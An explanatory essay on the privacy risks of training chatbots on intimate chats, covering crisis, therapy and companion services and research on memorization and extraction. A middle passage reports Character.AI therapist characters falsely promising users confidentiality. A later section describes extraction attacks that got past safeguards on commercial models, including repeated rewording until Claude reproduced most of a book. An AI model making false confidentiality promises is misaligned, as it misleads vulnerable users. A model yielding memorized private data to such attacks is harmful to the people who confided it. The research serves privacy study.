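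People would therefore still have to check some of the automated ratings, but they could read far fewer chats. A company needs a random sample of about 2,400 chats (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02²) to estimate how often the software and human reviewers agree, to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The sample size hardly depends on how many chats the software has rated. Repeating the check for 50 combinations of rule, language and model version would take 120,000 chats, less than 1% of the 15.6 million in the earlier calculation.

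The software wouldn't have to agree with people every time, because the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI often disagreed with each other. A program that matched one clinician about as often as a second clinician did might be just as consistent. It would probably also be cheaper than a contractor, who costs $2 per chat when earning $50 an hour and reading 25 chats an hour.

Companies could also have reviewers rate replies to invented conversations, or to real ones that users had specifically agreed to share. But reviewers would then probably see fewer of the messy, serious conversations that most need checking.

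### Being read by a stranger and being learned by a model

Automated rating would mean that no person reads many users' chats, but it wouldn't keep those chats out of training. Having a stranger read a chat is a different harm from having a model trained on it, and people can reasonably mind one more than the other.

A human reader understands a disclosure straight away and may recognize the person who wrote it. A contractor from the woman's town might work out who she is from the fourteen months of sobriety, the affair with a colleague and the AA sponsor, even if a filter had removed every name. Confidentiality rules and access logs make the contractor less likely to tell anyone, but the contractor may still remember what she wrote.

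She might feel exposed even if the contractor didn't know who she was, especially if she had turned to a chatbot because she didn't want another person to know. Tech Times UK reports that users routinely ask ChatGPT to keep secrets. ChatGPT can't do that, because it doesn't control which chats OpenAI sends to reviewers.

A model can be trained on a user's chat without anyone reading it. A secret in that chat could leak through the model only if the model retained the details and then produced them for someone else. That may never happen, but if it did, the secret could reach any of the model's users.

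Either harm can occur without the other. Staff may read a chat while investigating abuse and never use it for training, and a chat can pass through automated filters into a training dataset without anyone reading it. The two harms also require different protections. Removing duplicate text from training data doesn't stop people from reading chats, and access logs can discourage a curious contractor but don't affect what a model learns.

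ChatGPT's main training setting controls both training and human review for model improvement, so users can't use it to allow one and refuse the other. One person might be happy for a model to learn from their messages about grief as long as nobody read them. Another might accept a single reader bound by confidentiality, but not want the same messages used to train a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

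## What happens to disclosures made to therapy, crisis and companion services?

The company behind a general chatbot can try to filter out the few percent of conversations that people would badly want to keep private. Crisis lines, therapy apps and companion apps can't do that, because nearly all of their conversations are intimate, so any training on those conversations would use people's disclosures. The best-known dispute about this predates ChatGPT and involved a charity.

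### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is a US nonprofit whose volunteers have counselled people by text message since 2013. In January 2018 it licensed transcripts of these conversations, with identifying details removed, to Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had helped create two months earlier. Loris used the data to develop AI that helps customer service agents judge a customer's mood and choose a reply. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, Loris advertised that the intelligence at the core of its AI came from analysing nearly 200 million messages.

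*Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* (Reierson, 2024) quotes a 2016 web page on which the charity ruled out commercial use of the data with the words "Never ever ever". By the end of July 2017, the page redirected to one without the promise. Reierson, a former volunteer, also points out that the same person ran both the charity and Loris when they made the deal.

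People who texted the charity received an automatic reply with a link to its terms, and the charity treated them as having consented. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), the founding board member danah boyd wrote that no one in crisis reads legal language and that "A ToS [terms of service] is not consent". Loris also received the words of volunteers, who wrote half of each conversation, and some of the texters were children.

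Politico reported on the arrangement on 28 January 2022, and Crisis Text Line at first defended it. In *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, the charity said that it had never shared personally identifiable data with any company. Its software removed names, addresses, cities, phone numbers and social media handles, and was designed to remove too much rather than too little. The charity also quoted the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that had called it "a model steward of personal data".

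EPIC (2022) replied that the charity had taken this praise out of context. The praise came from a 2018 letter based on a discussion about sharing data with academics, and EPIC had not known about Loris when it wrote the letter. More importantly, EPIC argued that no scrubbing technique or wording in the terms could make the commercial use acceptable. The charity was defending itself against the charge that someone could identify a texter, which better filtering would answer. EPIC's complaint was that a company was making money from people's worst moments, and filtering would not change that.

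Three days after the Politico story, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. Its announcement, *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022), added that Loris had accessed no data since the start of 2020. Deleting the messages would not have changed any model that Loris had already trained on them, and the announcement does not mention models.

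The charity's chief executive defended its record again in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (Trujillo, 2025), writing that it had never monetized personally identifiable information and had gained nothing financially from sharing data with Loris. That may be true, but the charity held a significant share in Loris, and boyd recalls that some board members saw dividends or a sale of the stake as a way to fund the crisis line. Trujillo also wrote that the charity changed course because data ethics had "evolved rapidly". This is unconvincing, because the charity had called commercial use "gross" on its own website in 2016.

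Money was not everyone's motive. As boyd understood the plan, Loris would build tools to teach people the skills that crisis counsellors learn, and if enough people learned them, fewer might need a crisis line. But by March 2018 Loris was offering a trial version of customer service software. Even if a texter had somehow learned of the original plan and approved of it, that would not have been consent to customer service software. With hindsight, boyd would have voted against creating the company.

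Crisis Text Line has since put a short plain-language summary at the top of its privacy policy, and people can text DELETE to have their transcripts erased. However, the policy, updated in April 2026, still allows the charity to share anonymized data with third parties "for any reason". The charity keeps such data indefinitely and cannot take back what it has already shared. It ended its relationship with Loris, but the policy does not repeat the old promise to avoid commercial use.

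### Talkspace's data bank

Talkspace has connected people with human therapists by text, audio and video since 2012. In April 2026, Proof News' *Woman’s Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court* reported that Talkspace's chief executive, Jon Cohen, had told investors that the company had "one of the largest mental health data banks in the world". Cohen said it held 140 million messages, 8 billion words and 6.2 million assessments.

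If all those words are in the messages, the average message has about 57. At that length, 500 messages between a patient and therapist would contain around 28,000 words, in which the patient might describe a marriage, a job, a childhood and a diagnosis. A psychologist told Proof News that a therapist might write down only a few sentences after a traditional session. The fuller record is much more useful for training but also more dangerous to keep. The woman in the headline is a nurse whose former employer obtained her messages through a court order and used them against her in a discrimination case.

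Talkspace announced in August 2025 that it was building language models from de-identified clinical data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Talkspace boosts AI investments, plans to build out behavioral health LLMs*. Behavioral Health Business' *Talkspace Has Big Plans for Its LLMs* (2025) reported that the company was also considering licensing the models to other organizations. On an earnings call in February 2026, Cohen said that the company had trained and fine-tuned its model on its "massive mental health data set" (transcript, Talkspace 2026).

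The resulting chatbot, Tee, launched in June 2026. Talkspace's *Tee Privacy Policy* (2026) describes it as an AI "well-being guide" that provides no diagnosis or treatment.

Therapy conversations are convenient for post-training because each patient's message already comes with an expert's reply. But good therapists repeat what patients tell them ("you said your father stopped speaking to you after the wedding"), so even a model trained only on the replies would learn to write some of the patient's story.

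According to Proof News, Talkspace patients accept a privacy policy that discloses the use of their communications to "develop new products". Talkspace's *Notice of Privacy Practices for Members* (2025) also allows the company to de-identify health information and then use or disclose it for any purpose "without your further authorization or consent". The notice gives developing AI tools as an example. US health privacy law generally allows this because its restrictions don't cover properly de-identified data.

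A new patient could easily miss that sentence. Talkspace's *Informed Consent* form, which people accept to start therapy, refers them to the notice for other uses of their information. The sentence about AI is in the last item of a long list in that notice, after items on court orders and military authorities. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist, told Proof News that therapists get a lot of training in how to obtain informed consent, whereas users of an app "just click it".

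Patients who do find the sentence have few options. According to Proof News, Talkspace's general privacy policy lets people in the European Union opt out of some uses of their data, but not people in the United States. They can ask the company to delete their data, but in the policy Talkspace tells anyone uncomfortable with how it uses information not to use the service. For someone whose insurer covers Talkspace but few other therapists, that could mean going without therapy. ChatGPT users in the United States, by contrast, can turn off training and keep using the chatbot.

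Organizations can negotiate stricter limits on how data is used. New York City pays for Talkspace to treat teenagers, and a city health department spokesperson told Proof News that the company may use their data only to provide the service. If that rule also covers de-identified data, teenagers in the program are better protected from having their data used for training than adults who pay for their own therapy. Shout, a UK helpline that runs on Crisis Text Line's software, told the BBC that a strict agreement limited what the American charity could do with Shout's data and that none of it had gone to Loris.

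Talkspace restricts what other companies can do with Tee's conversations. It uses AI services from Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic for supporting tasks such as security, and its contracts prohibit them from training on users' information. Talkspace also promises to get explicit permission before sending these companies anything personal, even though in most cases they keep nothing after processing a message. So it can clearly ask users about a particular use of their data. But under its notice to therapy patients, it needs no separate permission to train a model on years of their messages once it has de-identified them.

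Tee also seems hard to reconcile with an earlier statement by the company. In 2022 three US senators asked whether Talkspace let companies such as Google and Facebook use patient data. Its chief legal officer replied that data about people's treatment was "strictly used for therapeutic purposes". Talkspace states in its own policy that Tee does not provide treatment, which would weaken any argument that a mental health chatbot serves such a purpose.

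Patients also can't know who will control their data later. In March 2026 Universal Health Services, which runs hundreds of psychiatric facilities, announced it would buy Talkspace for $835 million. Someone who texted a Talkspace therapist in 2014 could hardly have foreseen that a hospital company might one day own a chatbot trained on those messages.

### Companion apps that promise secrecy

Talkspace's patients at least start with a human therapist who has a professional duty of confidentiality. Companion apps have no such therapist, but their chatbots may claim to offer the same confidentiality.

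In *No license required*, consumer advocates Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five of the most-used generic "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI, a platform where people talk to characters that they or other users have created. They posed as a user with mental health problems and had an open-ended conversation with each character. When they asked about confidentiality, all five said the conversation was confidential. One replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise."

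The promise was false, because Character.AI says in its privacy policy that it collects users' chats, and in some cases their voice data, and may share user data with third parties. The platform also forbids characters that give medical advice, but the testers easily found some.

Five conversations can't show how often this happens across the platform. Even if the characters had been a random sample, five out of five would be consistent with a true rate as low as about 55%. But the testers chose popular characters, so many people have probably talked to them. The result is also easy to explain, because a model that plays a therapist will tend to write what therapists say, and therapists tell clients that sessions are confidential.

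A chatbot's false promise of confidentiality undermines consent more than an unread policy does. A user who asks "Will you tell anyone?" is being careful, but gets a clear answer that contradicts the company's terms. That answer gives them more reason to confide without checking the terms.

A company's right to collect and share chats does not show that it trains on them. If it does, licensing the model can pass on what it learned to other companies, even if no chats are shared. In August 2024 Character.AI licensed its language model technology to Google in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Someone reading a privacy policy to see who might receive their chats would probably not think of a licence for the model.

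Regulators have started to look at how companion apps use what people tell them. Replika, made by the US company Luka, gives each user an AI friend or partner. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. The Garante found that Luka had not identified a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, which EU law requires for processing personal data. It also found that Luka's privacy notice was inadequate and that the company had no way to check users' ages, even though it said it excluded minors.

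The fine did not settle whether Luka could lawfully train on users' conversations. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into that question, asking what data Luka used to develop and train its model, how it had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymized the data. Splitting the case makes sense, because a company might have good grounds for processing a message to answer it but none for using it to build its next model.

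### Better crisis tools, and what a patient would need to know

The best argument for training on such conversations is Crisis Text Line's use of them. When more people text than its volunteers can answer, an algorithm puts those in most danger at the front of the queue. The charity built the algorithm with data from over 200 million messages and says it is 86% effective at identifying texters at imminent risk. The charity gives no false alarm rate, but false alarms do limited harm here because they make other people wait longer without denying anyone access.

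The former board chair boyd supported both this use of the data and its use to train counsellors, without texters' explicit consent. boyd argued that it would have been unethical not to, because the charity exists to help people in crisis and each texter benefits from what it learned from earlier ones. This is a strong argument for tools that the crisis line itself uses, but it does not justify customer service software, which gives texters nothing in return. Tee falls somewhere in between, because it is meant for people with mental health problems, but the company sells it and the patients whose messages were used to develop it may never use it.

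Cohen argues that Tee is needed because general chatbots were not built for mental health, and supporting people safely means challenging distorted thinking and recognizing delusions. OpenAI's own work on psychosis and suicidal thoughts shows that the need is real, but it is less clear that a model trained on therapy messages meets it. KFF Health News' *Your new therapist* (2026) reported that outside researchers and even company representatives had told US officials that there was little evidence that mental health chatbots work and that existing studies contradict each other.

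Developers can also build these tools in other ways. Hengesbach and Winters describe a therapy chatbot whose developers trained it on a dataset based on current best practice in therapy and psychology. In a trial, people who used it reported less anxiety and depression. Crisis Text Line is now also helping to write standards for how AI products should respond to young people at risk of self-harm, according to Common Sense Media's *A New Partnership with Crisis Text Line to Develop AI Safety Standards*.

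Real transcripts are probably hardest to replace when training a system to detect risk. Common Sense Media notes that young people in crisis often express distress indirectly or let it build up over a conversation. An expert inventing such messages would miss many of the ways people express distress, but experts can more easily write good replies. To use as few disclosures as possible, a company could therefore train its risk detector on real messages, with permission, and have clinicians write the training examples for its chatbot.

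That permission would mean little unless people knew what they were agreeing to. *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing*, an essay in WIRED, imagined the charity telling texters that their conversation would help its for-profit subsidiary build a customer support tool, and asked whether they would keep texting. Many wouldn't, which is a good reason not to ask someone in the middle of a crisis, but also a reason to doubt that texters had agreed to this use of their conversations.

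A therapy platform could ask at a calmer moment, in words like these:

"We'd like to train a chatbot on the messages you and your therapist write. We'll remove names and similar details, but your story will stay in, and someone who knows you might recognize it. We may sell the chatbot or license it to other companies. Once we've trained it, we can't take your messages back out. If you say no, your therapy won't change."

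This request takes less than a minute to read. Its last sentence matters most, because a patient who needs the therapy can't freely refuse if refusing means losing it. The platform should also ask therapists, who wrote half of the conversation and may know better than their patients what it would reveal.

A crisis line could ask for permission to use a conversation after it ends. Crisis Text Line already sends an optional survey at that point, which may ask people for permission to publish their feedback without their names, and it could add a question about the conversation itself. But people who felt helped would be more likely to answer and agree. The data would be missing people who stopped replying, whose conversations are the most important for training a risk detector. A crisis line might reasonably decide that this gap would harm its own triage system too much, and use the messages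 without asking. A company that wanted them for a product would find that much harder to justify.

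## Can a model repeat what a user confided?

A language model can repeat parts of its training text word for word, including details that appeared in only one document. Researchers call it memorization when a model stores such text, and extraction when someone gets the model to output it. They have extracted most of a novel from commercial chatbots, and email addresses from models trained on medical chats with invented patients. A confession typed once into ChatGPT is much harder to extract than a famous novel, and the difficulty depends mainly on how often the confession appears in training and at what stage.

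### Why models memorize some text and not the rest

The training penalty of −log p pushes a model towards each correct word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. After "Alcoholics", a model might give "Anonymous" a probability of 0.99, so the push is 0.01. If the next word is a rare surname with a probability of 0.0001, the push is almost 1. Unusual wording therefore changes the model more each time it appears. But one push rarely makes a rare word the most likely one, and the model has to get every word right to reproduce a sentence.

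Each repetition of a text in the training data adds to its effect on the model. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training pairs of models whose data differed only in some planted text, including book passages, biographies and chats, with each item planted up to 256 times. Models with 8 billion parameters memorized text after fewer copies than models with 1 billion. The same number of copies had less effect among 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) than among 100 billion, so memorization depends on how common a text is relative to the rest of the training data.

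Memorization also depends on when the text appears in training. When the planted text appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized it. The model memorized more when the text appeared only in the last quarter than when it was spread throughout training. This is a reason to worry about post-training, which comes last and uses much less text than pre-training.

OpenAI removes duplicate text from its training data, which helps with exact copies. But someone going through a divorce may describe it to a chatbot in thirty conversations, in different words each time. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of the same biographies, and those models could still supply the facts. With many repetitions, the larger of these models did better than one trained on exact copies when given only a person's name. Retelling a story could therefore make its facts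 easier to recover, even if no sentence appears twice.

Later training can also make a model output text it seemed not to have memorized. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, trained models on text in which each email address appeared exactly once. After each tenth of the training, they tried 25,000 unrelated prompts. The models output some addresses soon after training on them and forgot others. Up to a third of the memorized addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on other text.

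The later text mattered because it contained similar names. The researchers found 177 of these delayed cases and repeated that part of the training without the later passages that overlapped with the names in the addresses. Only 10 of the addresses could still be extracted. So one user's data can help expose another's. However, an email address is probably easier to extract this way than a paragraph about an affair, because it is short and follows a familiar pattern.

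### Planting false secrets

Researchers need to know a secret to test whether a model has memorized it, so they often plant a false one. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues added one sentence containing a made-up social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model supplied the rest. The model was much smaller than its training data, so it could not have stored all of it.

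A planted secret also has known alternatives, so Carlini and colleagues could detect memorization too weak to show up in the model's output. They ranked all possible versions of the secret by the probability the model gave them, and defined

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one).

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values. If the model ranks the true number first, exposure is log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 29.9 bits, which is the maximum. If it ranks the true number 1,000th, exposure is about 19.9 bits. An attacker trying numbers in the model's order would need 1,000 guesses, compared with about 500 million on average without the model. In one test, the planted number ranked first out of a billion and was about 15 times as likely as the second-ranked number.

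*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses this measure to study training on example answers, because it can detect slight memorization that doesn't show in the model's own responses. The measure suits a confession less well, because a confession has no obvious list of alternatives. For the woman who relapsed, a tester could vary the day of the week she drank and the number of months she had been sober. Seven days and 60 possible months give 420 versions, so the maximum exposure is only 8.7 bits. Even the maximum score would show only that the model had stored two details of her story.

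Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. Google had trained it on the emails of millions of users, which makes it a close early parallel to training on chats. The researchers planted random phrases in the training data, each between 1 and 10,000 times, and trained the full model on a billion sequences. The rarest phrases left no measurable trace. Even after 10,000 copies, the model was only about 1,000 times more likely to write the planted phrase than a random alternative (an "exposure" of 10 bits), and the researchers still could not have extracted it.

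Smaller training sets gave very different results. The team trained separate models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, a US company whose emails became public during an investigation. Each set was a few megabytes. The team extracted three of ten real credit card and social security numbers from these models. Employees, not researchers, had typed these secrets into the emails, much as people now type secrets into chatbots.

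### From planted secrets to real text

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) examined GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on web pages. The model reproduced people's names, phone numbers, addresses and social media accounts, and 16 of the memorized passages contained private individuals' contact details. It also reproduced a long random identifier that appeared in only one of its training documents. This is the best-known evidence that a model can memorize text from a single document, but a document can repeat a string many times, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 memorized text that occurred only once in its training data.

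Later studies tested memorization more systematically by giving a model the start of a training passage and checking whether it wrote the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) used openings of 50 to 500 tokens and counted a passage as extracted if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The survey *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) reports results from similar tests on older models. GPT-Neo, with 6 billion parameters, correctly completed almost 60% of the training sequences tested, and OPT, with 66 billion, completed almost 20%. Larger models usually memorize more when trained on the same text, so OPT's lower score suggests that the training data matters at least as much as size.

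A test that gives the model only one attempt can miss memorized text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it departed from the original passage at one point and never returned to it. Chatbots usually choose at random among several likely words. With that method, the model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole continuation, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

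If each attempt to extract a passage succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Someone who tries many times may therefore extract a passage that seems safe after one attempt.

But those 1,000 attempts would also produce about 999 wrong answers. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attacker can often check a phone or credit card number by other means. Checking 1,000 different accounts of a stranger's marriage would be much harder. A friend or relative could recognize the true one more easily, and is also more likely to want to know.

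### Detecting that a chat was used

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a text judges from the model's behaviour whether it was in the training data. The attack doesn't recover any text, but it is harmful when being in the training set reveals something about a person. If a company trained a model only on messages to a crisis line, finding a person's message in the training data would show that they had contacted one. The same technique could in principle help users, for instance by showing that a company had trained on a user's chat after the user opted out.

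Membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, would rarely give a reliable answer at present. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack built using more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters. Some were trained on a given text and some were not, so the researchers could learn how the two groups differed before judging a new model. They scored the attack by the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random unused one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Under normal training conditions, the score stayed below 0.7.

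The score for identifying training texts rose when models read the same text more than once. For a model with 44 million parameters, it was 0.620 after one pass through the data and 0.744 after two passes through half the data. The researchers also found that texts read later in training tended to be easier to identify, but they found no correlation between success at identifying a text and success at extracting it. So a company may have trained on a chat that no one can extract, even if the chat can be identified as training data.

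### How much room a model has

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a model can memorize in total. They trained small models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so any information the models stored about them had to be memorized. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data they were trained on.

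Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token. If it spread this capacity evenly, a 500-token conversation would get about one bit, while a random nine-digit number needs about 30. Real models don't spread it evenly, so they store some texts in full, but a model this size can store only a tiny fraction of its training text.

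When trained on real text, the models first memorized individual passages, then increasingly learned general patterns once they reached their capacity to memorize. After training on a large dataset without duplicates, they could still complete some training passages exactly, but no more often than passages they had never seen. They did this using what they had learned in general about how such text continues.

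A model can produce a sentence that wasn't in its training data, so a fair test of memorization needs comparison texts from outside that data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compares 10,000 Enron emails from Pythia's training data with 2,000 that were supposedly not in it. Confessions call for the same caution, because a chatbot that continues "I drank on Friday after" with "fourteen months sober" may just be producing a common kind of sentence.

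The capacity estimate is reassuring about pre-training, but Morris and colleagues tested models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and their result concerns the average passage. A person worried about one very unusual conversation can't assume that the result applies to it.

### Post-training is riskier

The argument from capacity is much less reassuring when the training set is small. Developers can train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, instead of changing the whole model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that an adapter on one model stored at least 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold 20 million bits, or 2,000 bits for each of 10,000 conversations. That is enough for a name, a phone number and several sentences, though normal training would not necessarily use the capacity this way.

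Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tested actual post-training data using OLMo 2, whose developers have published its training data, including 939,000 example conversations from post-training. The researchers prompted the model to write a million whole conversations from scratch, then looked for the closest match to each in the training data. Many were nearly identical to a training example.

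The researchers compared meaning rather than exact wording, and estimate that comparing strings of text would have undercounted these matches by a factor of at least ten. In one match, the model reproduced a maths problem and its solution but changed the wrong answers in the multiple-choice list. If a model retold a story from a private chat with a different town and job, it wouldn't reveal where the user lives or works, but a close friend might still recognize them.

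Their results for reinforcement learning are more surprising. That stage rewards only the answers, so there is no obvious reason for a model to learn the prompts, yet a model trained this way reproduced some of its training questions exactly. The probability of some questions rose from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, a millionfold increase that still leaves them very unlikely. The researchers don't know why this happened. If it also happens when a company uses chats as prompts, the model could learn some of a user's words.

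Both models' training data consisted mostly of maths problems and general instructions, which resemble each other much more than people's confessions do. OLMo 2 was also more likely to reproduce examples when similar ones had appeared earlier in its training. The attack requires control over a conversation's formatting, which users of closed models such as ChatGPT don't normally have.

### The closest experiment to private chats

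In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) built a dataset that looks more like what people tell chatbots. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and gave each person an invented name, email address, city and date of birth. A language model then added follow-up exchanges that used these details, such as a request to edit an email to a doctor. The researchers fine-tuned several existing models, which means they trained them further on this small dataset.

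The attacker in the experiment knows a person's name and wants the other details. The attacker starts a sentence about that person, collects the model's most likely endings and keeps the best 50. For the medical conversations, the table gives the share of attempts in which the correct answer was among those 50. The figures before fine-tuning show how often a model could guess correctly without having seen the data.

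| Model and what the attacker knows | Detail sought | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), name only | Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5, name only | City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5, name only | Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5, name and the conversation without personal details | Email address | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5, name and the conversation without personal details | City | 8.0% | 22.6% |
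| Qwen2.5, name and the conversation without personal details | Date of birth | 0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, name only | Email address | 5.5% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, name only | City | 2.9% | 8.1% |

The models clearly learned something about particular people, but not enough to make the attack reliable. Five times out of six, the attacker's list of 50 possible email addresses doesn't include the right one, and when it does, the attacker still has to work out which one it is. The 0.2% for dates of birth is about what someone would get by picking 50 dates at random from a 60-year period.

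Larger models leaked more. When the attacker had a short summary of the person's symptoms and made five guesses, fine-tuning raised the success rate for guessing email addresses by 4.8 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 13.8 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. A 3-billion-parameter model showed no increase. Commercial chatbots probably run on much larger models, though their developers seldom publish the sizes.

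Attackers also did well when they knew only the format of the training conversations. When Furukawa and Oprea used generic medical text in that format, fine-tuning raised attackers' success at identifying cities by 14.7 points. The gain was 14.6 points when they used the person's own conversation with the personal details removed. So a company can't rely on attackers not knowing what a user wrote.

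Some features of the experiment made leaks more likely than they would be in ordinary chats. The researchers made sure the personal details appeared in the chatbot's replies, which are the text the model is trained to produce. The same person's details also recurred in several conversations, and the researchers trained the model on the dataset several times. The attack also requires the probabilities of individual words, which a chatbot's normal interface doesn't show.

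But people do ask chatbots to draft emails and letters, so their details often end up in the replies. A company that wanted a therapy chatbot might also fine-tune a model on a fairly small set of conversations in which each patient appears many times. These conditions are close to those of the experiment.

*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) found higher rates in chatbots built for specific tasks. When the attacker knew nothing about a conversation, up to 67% of the extracted values of some types, such as phone numbers, were correct. This rose to as much as 100% when the attacker knew part of a user's record. These are the attacker's best results, and they come from bots that have to fill in short, standard fields, whereas people describing an affair use their own words.

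These attacks differ in a more basic way from the one users would probably fear most, in which a suspicious husband or employer already has the user's contact details and wants the story. Furukawa and Oprea's attacker starts with a name, and sometimes a medical story, and looks for contact details.

*Hubble* contains some evidence on whether a model can link a username to what that person said. Wei and colleagues planted chats in the training data between people with random usernames and invented personalities and interests. When they gave a model a username and ten possible descriptions, it chose the correct description about as often as chance. It did better when given a description and ten usernames, choosing correctly 34% of the time for chats planted 64 times, compared with 10% by chance. Better attacks might recover more, and one dataset of invented small talk doesn't prove that a model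 can't reveal what a named user confided.

### What commercial chatbots have revealed

Companies train their chatbots to refuse some requests and may also filter their output, so results from open models don't directly apply to them, but both defences can fail. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) showed that an odd kind of prompt made ChatGPT stop answering normally and output memorized training text. The paper also reports tests of 17 open and partly open models.

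*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word, without the researchers trying to get around their safeguards. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers had to vary the request many times before the model complied. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% and refused to continue after the first chapter.

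These models had therefore memorized far more than their normal answers suggest, and safeguards only partly hid it. But the *Harry Potter* result was exceptional even among books. The team tried eleven books under copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. Many web pages quote and copy *Harry Potter*, and anyone can look up its first sentence. A private chat usually hasn't been copied widely, and an attacker usually wouldn't know how it begins.

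### What this means for a confession made once

The woman in the earlier example wrote about her relapse and her affair in a single conversation. If a company used it once in pre-training, among trillions of tokens, the Smart Compose and *Hubble* results suggest that the model would retain little or nothing specific to her. In post-training, the risk would be higher if the dataset were small, if the model were trained on the conversation several times, or if the chatbot had repeated her story in its replies. It would be higher still if she had told the same story in many other chats.

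To reveal her secret to someone who knows her, the model would also need to connect the secret to her. A filter that removed her name before training would make this much harder, but the model could still write "I was with a colleague I've been sleeping with since the spring" to a stranger who had begun a similar story. The stranger couldn't tell whether the model was repeating a real person's words or had generated a likely sentence. Such a leak might not harm her, but it could also go unnoticed.

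Outsiders can't settle this question by testing ChatGPT or Claude. Wei and colleagues could measure memorization because they had planted the text themselves, and Barbero and colleagues could do so because OLMo 2's training data is public. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic knows which chats each company trained on, at what stage, or how many times. An outside researcher who fails to extract a chat can't tell whether the model didn't retain it, safeguards blocked it, or the company never trained on it.

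The companies could run the test themselves by writing a few thousand fictional confessions, adding different numbers of copies to their training chats, and publishing the exposure for each stage. Google ran essentially this test on Smart Compose, and it did not make the model less accurate. Developers already report extraction rates for some new models, so a figure for private chats would be a modest addition. Until they publish one, the claim that a confession made once is probably safe rests on experiments with other kinds of text and mostly smaller models.

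### Has it ever happened?

None of these studies documents a chatbot revealing one user's private chat to another because it was trained on that chat. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a case would be hard to verify. Someone would need the original chat and an output that matched it in details too specific to guess, and the company would have to confirm that it had trained the model on that chat before the output appeared. The person who received the output would usually have none of this evidence, and the person who wrote the chat might never learn of the output.

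The closest known case to a model repeating what a user confided may be Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot built from people's private messenger conversations. Its developer withdrew it in January 2021 after users reported that it was giving out what looked like real names and addresses. However, Lee Luda reportedly chose its replies from a database of real messages, so it could have repeated people's words without having memorized them.

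People can mistake other failures for memorization. An account bug may show a user the titles or text of someone else's chats, but those come from the company's storage, and the problem ends when the company fixes the bug. If a chatbot mentions a user's own divorce in a new conversation, the likely source is its memory feature. When someone finds a stranger's chat through a search engine, the cause is usually a share link, as it was for the Grok conversations that became public in 2025. All three can happen even if the company never trained a model on the chat.

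A share link can lead to training later, though. Once a chat is on the open web, any developer that collects web pages may copy it, perhaps from several sites. A different company could then use the chat in pre-training, in more copies than the original provider ever held. Turning off training in the user's own account would not prevent this.

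## Can filters, separate spaces or privacy mathematics remove the risk?

None of these safeguards makes it safe to train on every intimate chat. A good filter deletes most names but leaves the story the user told. A separate space covers only the conversations people hold there, under rules the company can change. Differential privacy offers the strongest protection, but it makes models worse. It sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a model, so it guarantees little to someone who confides often and leaves many records.

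### What OpenAI's filter finds and misses

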